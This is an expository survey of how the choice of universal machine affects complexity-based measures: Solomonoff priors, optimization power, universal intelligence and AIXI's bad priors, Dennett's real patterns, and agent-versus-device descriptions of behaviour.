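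The number of machines grows quickly with the number of states. A machine with n states has 4n + 2 options for each of 2n situations, so there are 10,000 machines with two states and about 26.6 trillion with five. The 2012 paper by Fernando Soler-Toscano, Hector Zenil and colleagues on the output frequencies of small Turing machines covered the five-state machines, using symmetries to reduce the computation, and produced estimates for every string of up to 11 bits. General-purpose compression programs are of little use for strings this short.

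Delahaye and Zenil proposed in 2008 that agreement between different models of computation could show which ones are natural. If the output frequencies of several models approach one another, those models could give a stable definition of complexity. They later compared Turing machines with cellular automata, which update a row of cells by a local rule, and with tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from one end of a string and add others to the other end. They reported statistical correlations between their output frequencies.

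In 2020 Paul Vitányi, a co-author of the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, counted the method among the problematic ways of estimating it. One difficulty is that the theorem connecting K(x) with -log P(x) applies to a universal machine fed random bits. The frequencies among five-state machines are a different distribution, and the theorem doesn't establish how close the two are. Even for the right distribution, the theorem allows an error of a constant number of bits, which can easily exceed every difference in complexity among 11-bit strings.

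Relabelling affects the counts too. If each small machine applied some fixed rearrangement to its output before halting, the table would list the same frequencies against different strings. A correlation between Turing machines and cellular automata is evidence that models people find simple produce similar strings most often. But people designed both models to work on rows of symbols by small local steps, which may explain the agreement. A stricter test would fix the ranking of the strings in advance and compare it with the frequencies in models that were not designed this way. Disagreement would seriously weaken the claim to have found a stable definition, while agreement would greatly strengthen the case for a natural class of machines.

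### The machine as a prior

If no argument singles out a machine, we can treat the choice like any other choice of prior probabilities. A universal prior is in effect a weighted average of all the hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and changing the machine changes the weights. Tom Sterkenburg, a philosopher of science, used this fact to examine the claim that Solomonoff's theory justifies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations.

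The argument for the claim looks circular on close inspection. The argument is that preferring simple hypotheses seems reliable because the prior gives them more weight and provably converges to the truth in every computable world. But the proof of convergence uses only the fact that every computable hypothesis has some positive weight, so it would still hold if we swapped the weights of a simple hypothesis and a complicated one. Sterkenburg concludes that the argument does not support simplicity as such. In his view, the theory's real assumption is that the data come from a computable process.

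Subjective Bayesians, who hold that prior probabilities express a person's judgment, can accept this. Neth quotes Leonard Savage, who was not distressed that his theory failed to guarantee agreement among honest people. On this view, someone who uses a machine on which "grue" is simple has made an unusual judgment but no mistake in reasoning.

The drawback of the subjective reading is that "x is simpler than y" becomes a statement about a person's judgment whenever the difference in complexity is smaller than the translation constant. Avoiding this would require deriving the weights from requirements that everybody accepts. Müller's relabelling argument shows that such requirements could not be entirely neutral about how strings represent things, and nobody has proposed a set of non-neutral requirements that is generally accepted. Until someone does, the subjective reading seems the most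 accurate description of what people do when they pick a machine.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the universal prior can still reply that the differences between machines disappear in the long run. Neth argues that this reply works only for priors that nobody can use.

No program can calculate a universal prior. Its defenders usually propose approximating it, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. The result is a computable prior, and Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that every computable prior assigns probability zero to some computable sequence. As in the construction of a sequence that defeats a computable martingale, each term is the bit with the lower probability under the prior, given the earlier terms. Each term therefore has probability at most 1/2, so the whole sequence has probability zero, although a program can print it by computing the prior.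 Letting the search time grow with the amount of data doesn't help if a program sets the schedule, because the result is still a computable prior.

Two approximations may therefore give probability zero to different sequences, in which case the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins no longer applies. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under another, the first must also give positive probability to shared evidence driving the two toward complete disagreement.

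For example, suppose one forecaster is certain that a coin is fair, and another thinks it is equally likely to be fair or to produce 0s forever. After twenty 0s, the second forecaster is almost certain that every toss will be a 0, while the first still gives that event probability zero. Further 0s widen the gap. At the start, the second forecaster thought there was an even chance of this disagreement.

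So defenders of the prior who rely on convergence must accept that no person or machine can calculate it. If they use approximations instead, they lose the guarantee that the choice of machine stops mattering, and they must also choose between methods of approximation.

The argument shows that approximations can fail to converge, but not that they usually fail. Suppose that two agents use different machines, but both take as hypotheses a fair coin and every sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, meaning that the first n bits take at most some fixed power of n steps. If a program exceeds its time limit, both agents treat the rest of its sequence as fair coin flips. An interpreter between ordinary machines slows programs down at most polynomially, so the agents have essentially the same hypotheses with different weights. They therefore give probability zero to the same events,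 and their forecasts converge almost surely in the sense of the theorem.

Neth anticipates this sort of answer. He objects that any rule forcing all approximations to converge excludes some computable sequences in advance, while the universal prior was supposed to be able to learn every computable pattern. This is a good objection to calling the approximations universal, but a weaker one to the claim that the machine's influence fades, because Putnam's theorem applies to every computable forecaster, not only to approximations of Solomonoff's prior. Whether two particular approximations converge depends on whether they give probability zero to the same events, which mathematicians can investigate case by case.

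A defender might also say that an agent's real probabilities are those of the universal prior, and that the approximations are only tools for calculating them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since such an agent can represent and act on only computable ones. A comparison with ordinary calculation supports him. It is reasonable to say that an engineer who rounds off π is calculating with π, because she can bound her error. Someone who approximates a universal prior cannot do this in general, because a program that produced estimates with error bounds as small as we liked would compute the prior.

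## Optimization and intelligence measured by improbability and simplicity

An odd choice of universal machine reduces a forecaster's accuracy by only a limited amount, although the loss may come at a bad time. Several writers on artificial intelligence have used probabilities and description lengths to measure how strongly a system steers the world or how intelligent it is. Some of these measures need no universal machine. The best-known measure of intelligence does need one, and a bad choice does far more damage there than in forecasting.

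### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a measure of optimization in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He starts from the idea that a powerful agent steers the world into states that rank high in its preferences. The measure needs a preference ordering over outcomes and a base measure, which gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were optimizing. The optimization power of an outcome x is

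−log₂ (probability, under the base measure, of an outcome at least as preferred as x).

Suppose a caretaker wants as many as possible of ten lamps to be on, and the base measure treats each lamp as a fair coin toss. If all ten are on, only one of the 1,024 patterns is at least as good, so the score is 10 bits. If eight are on, the score is about 4.2 bits, because 56 patterns have at least eight lamps on. The same counts appeared in the test for too many 1s, since Yudkowsky's score is the negative logarithm of a significance level, with the preference ordering replacing the critical regions.

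Now suppose one master switch controls eight of the ten lamps. The base measure then has only three independent tosses, one for the master switch and one for each of the other two lamps. All ten lamps are on with probability 1/8, so the same result scores 3 bits.

In this example the wiring determines the base measure, but in many cases nothing does. Yudkowsky points out that people give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would hardly ever find it. These people are in effect using a base measure that already includes a human level of intelligence. He thought this was one reason people said AI had made no progress.

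The measure applies equally to a chess program and to natural selection because it ignores how the system works. A high score is also evidence of optimization, since an outcome that scores 40 bits would occur without optimization about once in 2^40 trials. But this holds only if we fix the ordering in advance. Any pattern of ten lamps scores 10 bits for someone who ranks it first, just as any string looks suspicious if we choose the critical region after seeing it.

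A commenter on the post objected that even a fixed ordering isn't enough to determine the strength of the evidence. If we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, then an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though it would be rare without one. The objection is sound and applies to significance levels in general. To weigh the evidence, we also need the probability of the outcome if an optimizer is present.

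Other commenters complained that the score doesn't account for the effort of searching. A system that climbs a single hill gets the same score as one that finds the highest of many peaks, if the two targets are equally small. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the size of the target, not the difficulty of one way of searching for it, because a problem that is hard for one mind may be routine for another. The score also doesn't reflect how much an outcome matters, since it uses only the order of the preferences. Setting a switch that decides whether the world survives scores one bit if the switch was equally likely to be in either position.

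The formula for optimization power does not include a universal machine, but the base measure can depend on one. For example, a universal prior gives x a probability of at least 2^-K(x), so the optimization power of x is at most K(x). A row of a million lit lamps scores a million bits if the base measure sets each lamp by a fair coin toss, but perhaps 30 bits under the universal prior, because a short program prints it. Changing the machine can change any score under the universal prior by up to the translation constant.

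### Expected utility as a short description

In economics and decision theory, a rational agent assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility. John Wentworth (2021) showed in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* that we can rewrite this as a rule about coding.

Suppose the agent's choice leads to outcome x with probability p(x), and let q be some other probability distribution over the same outcomes, which we keep fixed. The best code for q uses about −log₂ q(x) bits for x, so it gives short descriptions to outcomes that q makes likely. If the outcomes in fact follow p, the average description has length

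−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x).

For a utility function u on finitely many outcomes, choose any positive number α and set q(x) = 2^(αu(x))/Z, where Z is the sum of 2^(αu(x)) over all outcomes. Then −log₂ q(x) = log₂ Z − αu(x). Averaging over p gives

average description length = log₂ Z − α × expected utility.

Neither Z nor α depends on what the agent does, so the action with the highest expected utility is also the one whose outcomes have the shortest average description. Conversely, any distribution q that gives every outcome a nonzero probability defines a utility function, u(x) = log₂ q(x).

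Wentworth illustrates the idea with someone building a house. With α = 1 and the following utilities, Z = 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8:

| Outcome | Utility | Probability under q | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| finished house | 2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| bare frame | 1 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| stacked lumber | 0 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| scattered lumber | 0 | 1/8 | 3 bits |

A risky plan finishes the house with probability 3/4 and otherwise leaves scattered lumber. Its expected utility is 1.5 and its average description takes 1.5 bits. A plan certain to produce a bare frame has utility 1 and a 2-bit description. The builder prefers the risky plan by both measures.

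The result depends entirely on the model q. If we exchange the utilities of the finished house and the scattered lumber, the lumber gets the one-bit description, and the same formula counts wrecking houses as compression. The finished house's description is short relative to a code that we designed for someone who wants houses, not in any absolute sense.

So the word "description" does not imply Occam's razor or Kolmogorov complexity here. An agent whose q was the universal prior would want the world to be in a state that a short program can print, so it might well prefer an empty lot to a house. Unlike an ordinary utility maximizer's preferences, its preferences would also depend on the choice of universal machine.

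The identity gives a different way of looking at utility. The average description length equals the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from q. When the agent can't change the entropy, maximizing utility means making the world's probabilities as close as possible to those of the model. The mathematician Leon Lang, reviewing the post, compared this with machine learning, where one normally adjusts a model to fit the world, whereas here the agent adjusts the world to fit the model. Wentworth hoped that this would lead to better foundations for the theory of agents, because information theory has firmer foundations than the usual arguments for utility.

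The number of bits means less here than in Yudkowsky's measure because it depends on α. A finished house takes 2 fewer bits to describe than scattered lumber with α = 1 and 4 fewer with α = 2, although the builder makes the same choices. A commenter raised a related problem by imagining 2^100 possible states, of which an agent hates 2^98 chosen at random and likes the rest equally. It takes about 99.58 bits to pick out a state the agent likes, compared with 100 for an arbitrary state. The difference of 0.42 bits is exactly Yudkowsky's score for reaching a liked state if we count all states equally. The identity still holds in this world, but optimizing hardly narrows down the possible states.

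In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked about an agent that always wants more paperclips. Its utility has no upper limit, but a description can't be shorter than zero bits. Wentworth answered that the problem disappears if there are only finitely many outcomes. With infinitely many, every outcome may need infinitely many bits, but one can still need two bits more than another, and the agent's choices depend only on these differences.

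### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Yudkowsky and Wentworth both take the agent's preferences as given. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would apply to any human, animal or machine agent and would not depend on a particular goal. They collected informal definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and summarized them as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

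In their formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An agent's policy, written π, says what it does after each possible history. An environment μ says how likely each response is, and a program must be able to calculate these probabilities. Let V(π, μ) be the expected total reward of π in μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The universal intelligence of π is

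Υ(π) = Σ 2^-K(μ) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all such environments and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that specifies μ.

Legg and Hutter weight each environment μ by 2^-K(μ) because infinitely many environments can't all get equal weight, and they chose to favor the simple ones. They defend this choice with an intelligence-test question that asks which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers as well and gives 58, so anyone who answers 10 has used Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* calls their definition a conscientious effort but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Someone who rejects it still needs other weights, because the sum is undefined without them.

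The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. One such agent records which action earned the most reward after each observation, usually repeats that action and occasionally tries another. It scores higher than an agent that acts at random, because it can exploit regularities found in many environments. It also scores higher than the chess computer Deep Blue, which plays superbly in one rather complex environment but fails in trivial ones. An agent that also remembers its last two moves does better still, for example in an environment that gives reward only when the action differs from the previous one.

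The policy with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI gives each environment the prior weight 2^-K(μ), updates the weights after each response, and chooses the action that leads to the highest expected reward over the whole future. No program can compute AIXI, but Leike notes that some computable policies score arbitrarily close to it, since a table can store what AIXI would do in the first k steps, and later rewards add little to the score when k is large. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds.

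Legg and Hutter compare their definition of intelligence, Υ, with Martin-Löf randomness, which nobody can fully check either. They conclude that a definition should be as strong and clean as possible, and that practical tests can only approximate it. This answers the complaint that nobody can compute Υ. But Υ depends on the choice of universal machine, unlike Martin-Löf randomness.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that their measure of intelligence depends on the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine multiplies each environment's weight by a factor within fixed limits, which can change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines were simple, and suggested limiting the complexity of the machine. Hibbard (2008) argued that the measure needs some constraint on the machine to be unbiased.

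### Two machines that ruin AIXI

Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much harm the choice of machine can do. In their slightly different setting, environments may give rewards forever, later rewards count for less, and a policy's value is a weighted average of its rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. A universal machine here takes a program and the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. Feeding it random bits as the program gives the universal prior over environments.

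The first construction, the indifference prior, is for an agent that cares only about its first m steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. Given an ordinary universal machine U, a new machine V reads the first m bits of its program as a mask and runs U on the rest, but flips the agent's k-th action whenever the k-th bit of the mask is 1. When V is fed random bits, the mask is m fair coin tosses, so the actions U receives are also m fair coin tosses, whatever the agent does. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward over those m steps, which makes every policy optimal. The agent may be able to work out earlier bits of the mask, but it cannot use them to predict the next one.

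The second construction, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy. Choose a policy π, such as "always pull the first lever", and build V as follows:

- If the program starts with 0, V runs U on the rest, but only for as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, it pays a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.
- If the program starts with seven 1s, V does whatever U does on the rest.

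V is universal because it can run any program for U with seven 1s added to the front. A random program starts with 0 with probability 1/2 and with seven 1s with probability 1/128, so AIXI begins with odds of 64 to 1 that it is in a world with a trap. While it follows π, both kinds of world produce the same observations with the same probabilities, so the odds stay at 64 to 1.

If AIXI departs from π, it gets nothing with probability 64/65 and at most the maximum value of 1 with probability 1/65, so departing is worth at most 1/65. If following π is worth more than that, AIXI follows π. It will keep pulling a lever that pays 0.1 per turn even if the next lever pays 0.9, because it never tries the other one.

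AIXI can also predict worse than chance on a machine of this kind. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and the policy π predicts exactly one bit in three correctly. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI follows π and gets a third of the reward, whereas random guesses would get half. This doesn't happen if AIXI maximizes only the next reward, because the prospect of future punishment then doesn't affect its choices.

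### Moving the intelligence score

These constructions let Leike and Hutter raise or lower an intelligence score by changing only the machine. In their setting, universal intelligence is a policy's expected reward under the universal prior, so AIXI has the highest score by definition if the same machine defines both AIXI and the score. If the machines differ, three things can happen.

AIXI itself can be nearly as unintelligent as possible, because the dogmatic prior can make it imitate a computable policy whose score on an ordinary machine is close to the minimum.

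The score can also be rigged against an ordinary AIXI. If AIXI's first action is "left", one can choose a machine that gives 99.9 percent of the weight to a world where going left first leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any policy that starts with another action scores at least 0.999. This world depends on only one fact about AIXI, so a short program can describe it.

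Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, can come as close as one likes to the top score on some universal machine.

No policy can score exactly 0 or 1, because every machine gives some weight to an environment that always gives reward 1 and to one that always gives reward 0. Within those limits, saying that one agent is more intelligent than another means nothing until we name the machine. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property, because for any policy and any rival that acts differently, some computable environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival where their actions differ.

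### Why the invariance theorem gives no protection

Seven bits is a tiny translation constant for actual programming languages. In the other direction, U needs a header that describes U itself, the policy π and the odds. For a simple policy and a compact language, this header would probably take a few hundred bits, which is about the difference Kolmogorov accepted between reasonable machines. So requiring machines to imitate one another with short headers would not reliably exclude V.

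Predicting with V instead of U does almost no harm, because it increases the total logarithmic penalty by at most seven bits. But using V in AIXI can make the agent pull the wrong lever forever.

The invariance theorem limits how much the probabilities can change, but a small change can reverse a choice. Suppose that only two worlds matter, and that going left is rewarded in the first and going right in the second. If U gives the first world four times the probability of the second, and V does the reverse, their probabilities for each world differ by a factor of four, or two bits. An agent using U goes left and one using V goes right.

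A forecaster recovers from this kind of difference because she receives the data whatever she predicts, and each bad forecast moves weight away from the hypothesis that produced it. An agent's data, however, depend on its actions. An AIXI that uses the dogmatic prior predicts its own rewards correctly, and Hutter had proved that AIXI always learns to do this for the policy it follows. But it is wrong about what would happen if it acted differently, and it never collects the evidence that would correct this error.

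Leike's thesis gives a further example, in which the two machines assign every string the same complexity. It concerns AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI, which follows only policies whose claimed expected reward it can prove from a fixed set of axioms, such as those of arithmetic. Leike's machine does whatever U does, but also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and would behave differently if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, it never finds one and matches U on every input. But Kurt Gödel showed that this consistency cannot be proved within arithmetic itself, so AIXItl cannot prove anything about how good a policy is on this machine, and it never acts. The failure comes from how the machine is described, since it behaves exactly as U does.

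### Replies: better machines or more exploration

Hutter wrote in 2005 that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike concludes in his thesis that these results seriously challenge this claim, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of prior. Leike and Hutter still allow that AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI.

One reply is that nobody would choose these machines. Leike and Hutter say that we should count them as unnatural and that their theorems can guide the search for a natural one. This reply has some merit, because on an ordinary machine a program that punishes every departure from π is about as long as one that rewards every departure, so the two possibilities should roughly cancel out. The dogmatic prior is designed to upset this balance. The theorems show that universality alone doesn't prevent such behavior, but they don't settle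 how an AIXI based on, say, binary lambda calculus would behave. The reply still needs an account of which machines are natural, and no generally accepted account exists.

A natural machine would not solve the whole problem either. Laurent Orseau proved that, whatever its prior, an agent like AIXI fails to learn the best behavior in some computable environment. At some point the agent stops exploring because it doesn't expect further experiments to gain more reward than they lose, so it never discovers a better option that appears later.

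The other remedy is to make the agent explore more than it thinks worthwhile. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. With the dogmatic machine V, about one pick in 65 is a world without the added trap, and the agent may then try the second lever. If it gets any reward, it has refuted every program that starts with 0. Leike proved that, for any prior that gives the true environment some weight, the expected gap between this agent's expected future reward and the best it could still achieve tends to zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence (2025)*, which develops a theory of interacting learning agents, describes the problem with AIXI in the same way and also mentions Thompson sampling as a remedy.

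If the trap is real, the agent that tries the second lever gets nothing forever. It still counts as optimal, because it is compared only with what is still open to it, and no policy could do any better from then on, so the gap is zero. Leike and Hutter raise this objection to BayesExp, a similar agent that adds bursts of exploration to AIXI. BayesExp must take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. They leave open what a good criterion of optimality would be.

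The difficulty disappears in environments where an agent can always recover from its mistakes. Leike proved that if the reward lost in recovering from a mistake becomes small enough over time, and the agent discounts future rewards suitably, then the average reward per step that Thompson sampling loses by not knowing the environment tends to zero. In such environments, the choice of machine affects only how long the agent takes to learn, much as it does for a forecaster.

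When actions have permanent consequences, no method of learning can replace the prior. Hutter's example has two possible worlds. In one, going left first earns a reward of 1 forever and going right earns 0 forever, and in the other the rewards are reversed. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence, so it can base its choice only on the prior weights of the two worlds. Two universal machines can give the larger weight to different worlds, which leads to opposite choices.

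## Agents and goals as the shortest description of behaviour

Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent by the rewards it collects, so we must already know which system is the agent and what counts as its reward. For a thermostat, a worm or a trained neural network, both can be unclear. One way to settle both questions is to call a system an agent when a statement of its goal describes its behaviour more briefly than any account of its mechanism. For example, "it wants to win at chess" roughly describes what a chess program will do in a few words, whereas the program's code may run to thousands of lines.

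### Dennett's real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett came to this idea by asking whether beliefs and desires are real. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) starts from the fact that we predict each other well by assuming that people have beliefs and desires and act sensibly on them, a strategy he called the intentional stance. Prediction works only if there is a pattern to exploit, so he asked what makes a pattern real.

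Dennett printed six frames of 900 dots, each with ten rows of ninety. Every row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, forming five black squares that he called "bar code". He then added a little noise to some frames and a lot to others. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, but we can instead send "bar code, except for these dots". If the noise has flipped a quarter of the dots, an efficient list of the exceptions takes about 900 × H(0.25), or 730 bits, where H is the binary entropy function. If it has flipped one dot in a hundred, the list takes about 73 bits. If it has flipped half the dots, the list takes all 900 bits and the frame has no pattern left, although the same program printed it. Drawing on Chaitin's definition of randomness, Dennett counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever finds it.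 Martínez and a colleague at the University of Barcelona have since derived a criterion of this kind from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints one string when given another.

Dennett requires a frame's name to belong to a system that covers every possible frame, so that we can't count a frame as short to describe merely because we have named it "F". The longest names in such a system need 900 bits, and most frames can't have short names. But a complete system can still give short names to a few chosen frames, as Müller's machine does for its built-in string, so whether one particular frame of 900 dots has a pattern depends on the machine. Changing only the format matters less. If we write bar code in hexadecimal digits, hardly anyone will notice the regularity, but a short program can convert the digits back.

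Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off, to explain how a pattern of dots could be treated as having a mind. At every tick, a cell with three neighbours on turns on, a cell with two stays as it is, and any other cell turns off. People have proved that a universal computer can be built in this grid, and such a computer could play chess. A self-reproducing pattern that contains one would cover about 10^13 cells. Someone who recognizes the chess player can predict its next move by working out a good move, instead of applying the rule to trillions of cells for a few hundred thousand ticks. This method is easier but riskier, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine.

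The chess player's goal is much shorter to state than a grid of 10^13 cells, and predicting from it takes far less calculation. Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of the statement, because it ignores how long a program runs. Dennett cared at least as much about the saving in calculation, and this difference between his idea and its formal counterpart causes trouble for the later definitions.

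### When two descriptions compete

Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on a simple bar code pattern and accepts a high error rate. Brown has found a complicated regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and errs only 5 percent of the time. Brown says his pattern is the real one. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his simple method lets him place more bets. Dennett sees no grounds for saying that only one of them is right.

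If we need to reproduce the data exactly, we can choose between Jones and Brown by description length. Suppose Jones is wrong about a third of 900 dots. Listing his exceptions takes about 826 bits and listing Brown's takes about 258, so Brown's full description is shorter unless his rule takes over 568 bits more to state than Jones's. For 9,000 dots the limit is ten times as high, so with enough data Brown's description will be shorter, however hard his rule is to apply.

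Dennett's other case is harder to settle this way. Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella by attributing beliefs and desires to her, and they agree about most of them. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can blame noise for his failure, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thinks both could predict well over the long run, with no pattern in their successes that either could use to improve. There would then be "two different, but equally real, patterns", and the choice between them would depend on the observer's purposes.

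The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared such rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett rejects the comparison because rival interpretations can predict different actions. In terms of complexity, the rival interpretations are two descriptions of about the same total length, and a change of universal machine can reverse which one is shorter.

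Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved a uniqueness theorem that seems to count against Dennett. The theorem is part of computational mechanics, their theory of optimal prediction. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* mentions it but leaves open what it means for Dennett. Jones and Brown both accept a less than optimal forecast because it takes less work, so a theorem about optimal predictors does not rule out their disagreement.

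### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the intentional stance into a calculation. It describes a system as a device by giving a rule from inputs to outputs, and as an agent by giving a function that the system optimizes. We can describe any system either way. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it's too cold, heat" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo is purely reactive: it can play well, but it does not need to look ahead. Even so, "it wants to win at go" is a much shorter description of it than a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights.

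The calculation compares two weighted averages:

- Each device gives a probability to the system's next output, given everything so far. M_d is the average probability that all the devices give to the observed outputs, with each device weighted by its prior.
- For each goal, one works out the best actions in the given environment. The agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. M_g is the corresponding average over all goals and all error rates ε from 0 to 1.

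Orseau and colleagues give the two kinds of description equal prior weight, so the probability that the system is an agent is M_g/(M_g + M_d). The lengths of the two descriptions in bits are −log₂ M_g and −log₂ M_d. If the goal-based description is ten bits shorter, the odds that the system is an agent are about a thousand to one.

They tested this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small walled world with four coloured balloons. The possible goals were to reach each of the balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to the cell in front of it, which gives 24 situations and roughly 10^14 deterministic rules. The experimenters drew the paths themselves, so there was no hidden fact about whether an agent had produced them. In bits, the two descriptions had these lengths:

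| Path | As a device | As an agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 26 | 54 | device |
| straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 | agent |
| 66 steps to the blue balloon, which is 36 steps away | 121 | 104 | agent |
| along the walls, turning whenever one is in front | 29 | 66 | device |
| toward one balloon, then off to the green one | 93 | 44 | agent |
| 100 random steps | 204 | 208 | device (92 percent) |

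The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals there, with probability 1/(t+1) at step t. Without switching, the agent description takes 133 bits and the device description is shorter.

A code that treats all four moves as equally likely needs two bits per step. It would encode the random path in 200 bits, fewer than either description needs, so neither description captures a pattern in that path. The method still classifies the path as an agent's or a device's, because it has no third category. The same code would need 132 bits for the path to the blue balloon. Both descriptions of that path are shorter, so both patterns are real by Dennett's standard, and the agent's is stronger.

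Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on the list of goals. If we add a fifth goal that rewards every step round the loop, the circling system takes the best action 25 times out of 25. By the formula of Orseau and colleagues, describing it as an agent then takes about 7 bits, of which 2.3 pick out the goal and 4.7 allow for the unknown error rate. Circling would therefore count as an agent's behaviour, by a margin of about 19 bits. Orseau and colleagues give a similar example, in which one might be tempted to say that the system following the walls "wants to avoid walls", but that goal was not on the list either.

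For this reason they call the probability subjective, or relative to an observer. It depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases, and they suggest the prior could also reflect the limits of what the observer can compute.

### What a universal prior does to the comparison

Instead of listing devices and goals by hand, an observer could give each one the weight 2^-ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its shortest program. The difficulty, as Orseau and colleagues point out, is that a single program of fixed length c can take any goal, work out the best actions and carry them out. Adding this program as a header turns any agent into a device, so the device description is at most c longer than the agent description. The odds in favour of "agent" therefore can't exceed 2^c to 1, however purposeful the behaviour.

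Conversely, a short program can turn any deterministic device into an agent whose goal is to do exactly what the device does, though the description also needs a term for the error rate that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. With universal priors, the comparison between agent and device therefore depends mostly on a few fixed program lengths, which change with the choice of universal machine.

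Orseau and colleagues consider Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which penalises computing time as well as length. It penalises a device for the time it spends planning its moves, but not an agent, because the definition of an agent already includes choosing the best actions. Almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest giving a goal of length ℓ the weight 2^-2ℓ. If a device is rewritten as an agent whose goal is to behave like that device, the device's length then counts twice, so the rewritten description gets less weight. The factor of two is a choice, and a different factor would move the line between agents and devices.

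*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) avoids this comparison. It scores a decision by how well one can predict it by assuming the system optimizes a given utility function. This method needs no prior over mechanisms, but someone has to supply the utility functions.

### Kosoy's definition

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents as a basis for AI safety, wants to identify agents and their goals from behaviour. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she objects that no theorem usefully limits the dependence of Legg and Hutter's measure on the universal machine, and that the measure treats reward as one of the agent's observations. She also notes that inferring goals from behaviour is difficult because every policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that policy.

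One approach is to measure the length of the policy itself. If a system distinguishes 1,000 observations and has four actions, a table of its responses takes 2,000 bits, and most such tables can't be shortened. *Goals and short descriptions* contrasts these tables with policies trained on a reward function, which have shorter descriptions. But brevity can't be enough, since a system that always takes the same action has a very short program and no apparent goal.

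Kosoy's measure compares the policy with randomly chosen programs. It appears in *PreDCA*, a summary of a protocol by which an AI would identify its user and infer what the user wants. The goal-directedness of a policy π toward a utility function U is

g(π | U) = −log₂ (probability that a random program does at least as well as π, judged by U).

If one random program in 2^50 does as well, g is 50 bits. This is Yudkowsky's optimization power with policies in place of outcomes, a connection that Kosoy has drawn herself. The probability that U is the system's utility function is then proportional to

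2^(g(π | U) − K(U)).

A goal is credible when the policy serves it much better than chance would, by more bits than the goal takes to state.

Subtracting K(U) ensures that a utility function gets no credit if it rewards the policy only for being itself. Suppose the shortest program for the policy has 1,000 bits. Only programs that behave identically score as well, and a random program is one of them with probability about 2^-1000, so g is about 1,000. Stating the utility function requires stating the policy, which takes about 1,010 bits, so the difference is about −10.

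This works only because we compare the system with random programs, not with random moves. If the system makes 10,000 yes-or-no choices and we compare it with coin tosses, g is 10,000 for the same utility function. The difference is then nearly 9,000 bits, and any system with a regular pattern of behaviour would seem to be aiming at that pattern.

The length of a planning program also matters. Suppose a system solves difficult puzzles whose rules and aim take 300 bits to state. The instruction to try every combination and use the best one might fit in another 100 bits. A random program is this exhaustive solver with probability at least 2^-400, so g is at most 400 and the score at most 100, however hard the puzzles are.

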